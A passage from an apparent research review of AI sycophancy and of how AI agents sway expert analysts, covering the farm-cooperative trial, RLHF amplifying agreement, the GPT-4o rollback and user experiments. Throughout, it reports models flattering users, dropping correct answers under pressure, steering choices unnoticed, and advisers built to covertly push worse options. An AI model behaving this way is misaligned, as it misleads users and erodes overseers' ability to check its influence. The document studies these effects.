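The experiment used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Someone who has studied farms for 20 years might have firm views on how to measure productivity and give them up less easily. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

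Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans in advance so that they cannot choose the analysis with the most striking result after seeing the data. An effect of 72 points would be hard to produce that way, so the late registration matters little for that finding, but it is another reason for caution about the recommendation.

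Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and reviewers assessed everyone's work without knowing who had used it.

| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Serious errors in method or code | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

These 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. With so few of them, the true rate of serious errors among such analysts could be anywhere from about a quarter to over four fifths. Still, the gap is large, and it complicates any argument for keeping agents away from questions of judgment, because an independent choice of method is of little use to the board if a coding mistake makes the result invalid.

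The agent probably reduced the errors a reviewer could find while influencing choices no reviewer would mark as errors. An audit of the 50 reports would have found serious faults in only three. The data scientist Turner (2026) observes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on judgment calls its author barely considered.

### The analysts' own accounts

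After the task, the analysts had to explain each choice without looking back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent's influence did not show in the analysts' confidence either, so a manager could not have used their confidence ratings to pick out the reports that most needed a second look. On a scale from 0 to 100, analysts who had followed all four leans rated their confidence in their conclusion at 71 on average, and those who had departed from at least one rated theirs at 73.

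These answers do not quite support press accounts that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. The analysts were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people who accept a colleague's argument often give it without naming the colleague. Nearly half of the analysts also did not claim the recommendation as mainly their own.

The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents were more clearly mistaken about what had influenced them. Researchers gave them property listings with altered prices, which influenced their valuations as much as they influenced students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

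The analysts didn't mention the agent, which is a problem for oversight even if they were sincere. A board that reads a clear justification signed by an expert will take it as evidence that she weighed the options herself, but in this trial the agent had often supplied both the choice and the justification.

### Persuasion or deference

Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is normally a virtue. The agent was honest, its arguments were sound enough to convince trained people, and both options were defensible. An analyst who knew little about farming may simply have learned something from a good case for measuring yield per hectare.

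The agents' leans were random, which weakens part of this defence. If the arguments for yield per hectare had been much better than those for yield per unit of cost, most analysts would have chosen yield per hectare regardless of their agent's lean. Instead, they chose whichever measure their agent argued for. Each analyst may have learned something true about one option, but few learned enough about both to compare them. KIberblick notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the alternative.

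The analysts would have had good reason to ask for the opposing case if they had known about the coin flip. Since they didn't, they could reasonably have taken the agent's preference as the considered opinion of a well-informed colleague, which would have deserved some weight even without an argument. Following it was not obviously irrational, and on any one choice it led to a defensible answer.

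Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have been persuaded or may just have gone along with the agent. The analysts repeated the agent's arguments afterwards, but this fits both explanations, because someone who just went along would also need a reason when asked for one. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. This suggests that some did go along, although they could have weighed the agent's arguments without typing anything.

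A different trial could separate the two by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons and others present the best case for each option before stating one. If analysts followed the unexplained preference just as often, the arguments would have mattered little. Ignorance of the alternative could not be the reason if analysts still followed the agent after reading both cases.

The more basic disagreement is about whether anything is lost when both options are defensible. Analysts working alone would also have chosen somewhat arbitrarily, based on their training or the method they used last. On any one report, replacing a person's habit with an agent's choice may do no harm. But the cooperative hired an expert partly for her judgment, and in most of these decisions it got the result of a coin flip instead.

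### Accepting answers without checking them

Deference to an AI is easier to identify on questions with right answers, because a person who adopts a wrong answer has not learned the truth from it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, letting it override both intuition and deliberate thought. The term does not cover someone who uses a calculator for one step of a problem and then judges whether the result makes sense.

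Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test consists of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is five cents, which is easy to check by addition.

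Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI assistant and varied whether its answers were right. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accurate advice raised people's scores, and faulty advice lowered them below those of people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

These problems are much easier to check than the choice between two measures of productivity. If people accept a wrong answer that they could disprove in seconds, they are unlikely to look hard for arguments against a defensible one. But a puzzle in an experiment has no consequences, so participants may have put in less effort than a professional would.

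*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from an AI makes people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This could harm oversight regardless of its effect on accuracy, because people who admit they don't know can still ask for help, while an analyst who has the AI's advice might see no need to consult a farming expert she would otherwise have asked.

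People's ratings of an AI's helpfulness do not give much warning either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser. The decisions were financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. One option was designed to be the best. One adviser was neutral, while two others secretly promoted a worse option, one of them using established influence tactics.

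The two advisers with a hidden aim raised participants' odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet most participants called these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% did, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 87% and 76%, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser, so helpfulness ratings barely distinguished one of the two from the neutral adviser.

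These experiments do not isolate the effect of fluent or confident prose. Herdagdelen and colleagues varied which side the agent took, and Shaw and Nave varied whether the assistant was right. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give people the same advice in polished and clumsy wording, or with and without expressions of doubt, and compare how often people checked it.

Expertise may help more when there are errors to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less but more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. The sample is small, and participants chose how much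 to delegate, so the invalid solutions may partly reflect differences between the people who delegated more and those who delegated less. If the pattern holds, rewarding people for how much they finish by a deadline would discourage experts from doing the checking that makes them useful.

### Many reviewers and one model

An organisation that doubts one analyst's judgment can ask several. Suppose the cooperative's board hires ten analysts whose agents all have the same lean, and they follow it as often as the analysts in the trial did. On each choice, eight or nine of the ten will take the same side. The board will see near-consensus among experts, but this agreement mostly reflects the agents' lean, because if the agents had leaned the other way, eight or nine analysts would have agreed on the other option.

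In the trial, coin flips decided which way each agent leaned, so the influence of different analysts' agents would tend to cancel out across many reports. Without assigned leans, the agent nearly always made the same five choices. Random choice would have produced that combination in only about 3% of runs. In ordinary use, two analysts who start separate sessions are therefore likely to work with agents that have the same preferences on every choice.

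IT之家 reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus, and that reviews of AI safety could lose their independence. For example, a safety team might use a model to analyse tests of that same model, and a second team might then use it to check the analysis. In a post on a survey of 1,260 researchers, Anthropic raises a similar concern about social science, suggesting that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape how people understand the economy and society.

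Giving the agents different opinions may not restore the variety. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares AI agents with human research teams on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Researchers' prior beliefs about the answer were a major reason the human teams' estimates differed. When two AI agents received a prompt stating an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some of their methods, but not in the way that people with that belief had.

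This resistance to a stated belief is partly a good thing, since an analyst's politics should not determine the result. But the spread among human teams was also useful because it showed readers how much the answer depended on choices of method. If every team used the same agent and got nearly the same estimate, the answer would depend on those choices just as much, but readers would have less reason to suspect that it did. A board that wants an independent second opinion therefore needs to know which model the second analyst uses and whether she chose her methods before consulting it.

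## Tests of models: where sycophancy comes from and how common it is

In sycophancy, a model shifts towards the user's view, whereas in the farm cooperative trial people shifted towards the agent's. Researchers can measure sycophancy without recruiting participants by giving a model the same question with and without a user's opinion attached and comparing the answers.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

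Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Most researchers have blamed sycophancy on the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring answers, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

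Suppose a user says that fresh blood on a scan is an old calcification. One answer corrects her and another agrees. If raters choose the agreeing answer slightly more often, perhaps because it sounds kinder or because they made the same mistake, the reward model will score agreement higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training changes the probability of each answer by a simple rule:

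new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how hard the developer optimises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the chatbot agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time before this training, and raters pick the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. A standard reward model turns that preference into a difference in score of ln(62 ÷ 38), or about 0.49. After training, the chatbot will agree with the claim 29% of the time if β is 1, and 64% of the time if β is 4. Optimisation enlarges a small preference in either direction, so if raters had instead picked the correction in 62% of comparisons, a β of 4 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

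Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A chatbot trained on these reward models could therefore still learn to confirm many mistakes, even though the reward models favoured correction on most questions.

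In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. The effect was modest, though, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

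They then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote persuasive answers that agreed with each one. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Raters can only reward accuracy they can recognise. Researchers have also found that training models on human approval can make human evaluators worse at spotting wrong answers.

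### Doubts about the explanation

Sharma and colleagues noticed that their model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage. The table gives the range across the three models.

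| Share of sycophantic answers | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when challenged | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with a stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, agreement with stated opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a stage after preference training that rewarded answers a program could check and involved no human approval.

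These results don't fully rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. The three models learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and they are far smaller than commercial chatbots. Some of the fine-tuning examples may also have come from older chatbots already trained on human approval. But a developer who corrects only the preference stage will probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

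The raters' preference for agreement may also be partly justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable answers were in three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were more agreeable by 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. Results differed sharply between the collections for false claims about moral or personal matters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on rival answers, favoured validation by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values slightly penalised it.

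Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not remove the risk of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model on 20 such values and on the opposite of each. Although they chose values that were likely to favour agreement, the models trained to pursue them agreed inappropriately only slightly more often than those trained on the opposites (39.9% of cases compared with 36.9%).

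### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of sycophancy in a product is the update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

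*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not detect the model's sycophancy, and that the company had told testers to focus on tone and style without explicitly asking them to look for it. Some testers still said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

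Those A/B tests could hardly have caught this fault, because they measured whether users liked the model and the company had trained it partly on the same thing. The testers were more independent and did notice something, but they had only an impression, while the test numbers were favourable. The company failed to act on a warning as much as it failed to notice the problem.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, and returned users to an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company thought it had relied too heavily on immediate reactions.

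OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's users were rating answers to their own questions, which is a reason to suspect that their ratings contributed.

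### What the tests measure

Researchers test for at least four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Typical test | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a stated opinion | The user says which answer she favours, then asks | The model chooses her answer |
| Abandoning a right answer | The model answers correctly and the user objects | The model switches to a wrong answer |
| Praising weak work | The user asks for comments on a text and says she wrote it | The comments are kinder than they are without that remark |
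| Endorsing the user's conduct | The user describes a quarrel in which other people judged her to be in the wrong | The model tells her that she did nothing wrong |

Sharma and colleagues tested how five models from 2023 responded to users' opinions and challenges, and how they gave feedback. They found sycophancy in all five. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer.

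*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models, released between 2022 and 2024, on multiple-choice questions accompanied by a user's wrong opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. This overstates the effect of the opinion, because it includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference. If the same is true of a hospital's chatbot, a medical student's wrong opinion will affect its answers about as much as a consultant's.

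*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the most quoted figure, sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases. It tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on mathematics and medical questions. But the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66% of cases, and a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52%. About three quarters of the changes counted as sycophantic therefore left the user with a better answer.

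The wording of the challenge also matters a great deal. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that some of SycEval's objections named an alternative answer and others did not. In their own tests on small models, naming one raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14 to 49 percentage points. Some rise is unsurprising, since a model that drops its answer cannot otherwise tell which alternative the user has in mind. When they moved an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question, the rate at which one model gave way rose by 19 points, while another's fell by about eight.

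A model can also do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice. A hospital can learn little from a chatbot's handling of personal disputes about whether it will maintain a correct reading of a scan when a user disagrees.

### Models of 2026

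None of those percentages describes the models people use now. The broadest recent comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), covers 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's initial leaning than against it. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

Endorsing something false is a more serious fault than leaning towards the user, and models differ widely in how often they do it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on claims that called for correction or qualification. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. With a range this wide, an average across models would be of little use to a buyer choosing between them.

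The same model can also behave differently with different users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, all 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, by seven percentage points on average and by 21 in the worst case. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately an average of 14% of the time when users seemed open to disagreement and 34% when they did not. A doctor who sounds certain may therefore get fewer warnings than a hesitant one, even though her certainty doesn't show that she is right.

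Smaller studies had similar results. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on questions about language-processing research. Each question had two options, so a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time if users held each view equally often. On factual questions, the model's accuracy was 59.6% when a user kept pressing for a different answer. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which used language models as raters, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the models it compared, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were moderately to highly sycophantic. Many models also scored higher for sycophancy on personal conflicts than on conflicts at work, which is mildly reassuring for professional use.

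Even moderate agreeableness can have consequences. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), GPT-5.1 without special instructions left people surer of their ideas but no closer to the truth.

### What "are you sure?" tells an overseer

An overseer who doubts an answer will often ask the model whether it is sure. Gupta and colleagues cite an older experiment in which asking this, without giving any argument, changed the answer in an average of 46% of cases across ten models and seven tasks.

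Suppose a chatbot is right about 90 of 100 scans, and the doctor asks "are you sure?" about every one. If it changes its answer 46% of the time whether or not it was right, it will abandon about 41 right answers and five wrong ones. The answers it keeps are still right 90% of the time, so she learns nothing from asking. If she treats a changed answer as a sign of error, she will discard about 41 correct readings.

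Now suppose that the chatbot changes 5% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It will change between 10 and 11 answers, six of which were wrong, and about 96% of the answers it keeps will be right. The question is worth asking in this case. Its usefulness depends on the difference between the two rates, just as the usefulness of the doctor's overrides depends on both her hit rate and her mistaken overrides. A low overall rate of change would not be enough, because a chatbot that never changed its answer would be equally uninformative.

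How she asks also affects what she learns. If she writes "I think it's a calcification, are you sure?" and the model changes its answer to "calcification", it may only be repeating her suggestion. If she neutrally asks it to list the evidence for each possibility, she at least has something to compare with the image. Wang and colleagues found that models followed a wrong opinion more often when the user stated it as their own than when the user attributed it to other people. She would do best to ask before revealing any opinion.

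### Training a model to disagree

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) lists the main training methods for reducing sycophancy: adding examples designed to teach the model not to defer, retraining only the parts of the model most responsible for deferring, and lowering the reward when an answer agrees with the user.

Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with the false claim, the penalty is 0.49 points, the margin by which agreement outscored correction. Subtracting it from the score for agreement would keep the rate of agreement at the original 20%, but would not remove sycophancy that came from earlier stages. The penalty should apply only where the user is wrong, so a developer needs a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them, and agreement can be hard to tell from tactful neutrality.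 Shapira and colleagues have not tested the method in training.

A simpler option is to change the model's instructions. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. Its accuracy under repeated pressure rose from 59.6% to 81.9%. However, people who used this version found it less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the ordinary one, so a company choosing between them by user ratings would have picked the less accurate version.

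The more serious problem is a model that objects when the user is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress sycophancy by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs. Before steering, the model agreed with false claims 93% of the time when users wrote casually, but only 5% of the time when the wording was neutral. Steering suppressed agreement in general, including agreement with correct facts. It reduced agreement with correct facts by 30% under neutral wording, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove, and by only 3% under casual wording.

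Many tests would not reveal that a model objects to valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, use a measure of inappropriate agreement that does not count such objections. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* suggests both right and wrong answers and checks whether the model accepts the right ones and resists the wrong ones, both of which the doctor needs from her chatbot.

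## Experiments on people who use agreeable models

Sycophancy can make a user less accurate, more confident or more inclined to keep using the model. After the chatbot agrees that the patch on scan 412 is an old calcification, the doctor may file a wrong report, become surer of a reading she would otherwise have checked, or come to like the chatbot and consult it more often. These effects need not occur together, so an experiment that finds one does not establish the others.

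### Novices repairing a program

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether sycophancy stops people from correcting errors. In the study, 24 undergraduates repaired two machine-learning programs, one that predicted income and one that predicted wine quality. Each program had four planted faults, such as measurements on different scales. Every student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to begin the conversation with these guesses.

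Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions checked each message and flagged any misconception to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot received no further instructions and usually corrected the misconception, while the other was instructed to be sycophantic and usually endorsed it. The two were about equally accurate on general computer science questions.

Students using the less sycophantic chatbot achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance, compared with 5% when the same students used the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

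The students brought misconceptions to both chatbots, and relied on both, about equally often. But they over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot for 47% of their time with it, compared with 3% for the other. Part of this gap comes from the definition, because Bo and colleagues counted over-reliance only where the chatbot had confirmed a misconception, which the less sycophantic one seldom did. The performance of the repaired programs is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how anyone classified the conversations.

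Before and after each conversation, the students also rated how sure they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. Their wrong beliefs moved towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. The number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly between the two, so the chatbots mainly affected how strongly students held their beliefs.

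One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program did not have. The chatbot agreed that the problem existed and supplied irrelevant code, and the student spent several rounds trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", the student said afterwards. But disagreement did not always help. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly told another student that a program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The student, who had insisted that it was not overfitting, ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for having made it.

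The difference between the chatbots was probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because few chatbots have help from a model that knows the answers and few users are encouraged to state their guesses first. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved similarly when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. No students worked without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the sycophantic one made students worse or just failed to help them.

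### How agreement can raise confidence without adding information

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths studied this with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even.

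Suppose a participant thinks that "even numbers" and "even numbers rising by two" are equally likely rules, and that only one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by two. She tells the chatbot that she suspects the narrower rule, and it shows her 8-10-12. If she takes this to be a random example of the true rule, it is ten times as likely under the narrower one, so her confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to 91%, and then to 99% after a second such example. But if the chatbot picked both sequences to match her guess, she would have seen them whichever rule was true, so they should not change her confidence at all.

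Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. A person has some evidence, d₀, and states a hypothesis, h*. An unbiased source would reply with new evidence, d₁, drawn from the world as it is, whereas a sycophantic one draws d₁ from the world as it would be if h* were true. If people state each hypothesis as often as they believe it to be true, then for every hypothesis h

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

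People become surer of whichever rule they guessed, whether it was the narrower one or the right one, and no hypothesis gains support in the group as a whole. With unbiased evidence, perfect reasoners would converge on the truth if it were among the hypotheses they considered. The user's only mistake in this argument is to assume that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to her opinion, and she doesn't engage in wishful thinking.

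The balance depends on how people choose what to say. If everyone stated the hypothesis that seemed most likely, sycophantic evidence would push the whole group towards it, even if it was false. The United Nations University describes another formal model, in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief by answering each validation with a bolder version of her idea.

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds of the number game with GPT-5.1. After each new sequence, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

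| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants clearly ended up more confident when the chatbot confirmed their guesses and much less confident when it contradicted them. The effect on accuracy is less certain, because the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could easily be chance. Random sequences helped people find the rule far more often than ordinary GPT-5.1 did, but sycophancy may not explain the whole gap, because varied even numbers may reveal the rule better than sequences chosen only to disprove one guess. More people also dropped out before the final rating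 in the random group (16%) than in the group with confirming sequences (2%).

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants enthusiastically but not which sequences to show. Of this group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not obviously do more harm than ordinary GPT-5.1. In this task, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattering language.

The participants who saw random sequences found the rule most often and also lost the most confidence. A manager who took rising confidence as a sign of progress would have favoured the wrong chatbots. Checking the confirming sequences one at a time would not have revealed the problem either, because each was supposed to obey the true rule.

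### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy first, a soft sycophantic version that gently supported the user, and a hard sycophantic version that put agreement ahead of accuracy. All four answered 53% to 54% of neutral general-knowledge questions correctly.

| Version | Right answers after a user kept pressing for a different one | Accepted the user's framing of a personal problem | Discussions after which the participant was less confident |
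|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 50.5% | 3.6% |
| Soft | 44.7% | 58.8% | 7.0% |
| Hard | 8.7% | 71.6% | 9.7% |

The first two columns of results come from benchmarks, and the last comes from an experiment in which 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one, so a company would have no reason, based on these ratings, to make its chatbot more agreeable.

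Participants were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective or hard version than after talking to the ordinary one, but average changes in confidence did not differ significantly between versions. Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

The discussions gave no measure of accuracy, because the proposals have no agreed right answer. In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. They revised the emails after feedback from one of the versions. A language model graded the drafts on a scale from 0 to 5. The average improvement ranged from 0.24 points with the hard version to 0.34 with the objective one, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

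The hard version abandoned most of its correct answers on a benchmark, yet it did not measurably worsen people's emails. Most adults can write a complaint without help, and few hold a false belief that would spoil it. Bo's students had such beliefs and could not easily check them. Sycophancy probably harms accuracy most when a user's own mistake affects the result and she relies on the chatbot to point it out, as the doctor does with scan 412.

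Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the tone of the answers as well as the amount of agreement. People may have disliked being contradicted, or they may have disliked only the objective version's tone. If the tone was the problem, a developer might be able to keep the accuracy without losing users.

### Conviction in quarrels and politics

The largest experiments concern personal and political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. Participants then read an AI response that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. Another 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

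The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Participants' rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
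| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. It mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may be one reason for the effect on apologies. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

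Everyone in the two earlier experiments received an AI response, so some of the difference may come from critical responses making people doubt themselves rather than agreeable ones making them surer.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, and were more willing to use the sycophantic chatbots again.

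These experiments measured how sure people were of their views. They did not test whether people could override wrong AI advice, because no participant had to find an error in an AI's output. In the real quarrels, nobody could check who had been right. The results support the claims that agreement makes people surer and that people like it. An overseer who is surer of her judgment may be less likely to reopen a case, but neither group of researchers tested that.

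### Whether users notice

An overseer who knew that a chatbot was sycophantic could discount its agreement. After the experiment with the faulty programs, Bo and colleagues asked the 24 students whether the two chatbots had differed. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting, and twelve had noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they thought the less sycophantic one had offered more alternative ideas and helped them improve their program more.

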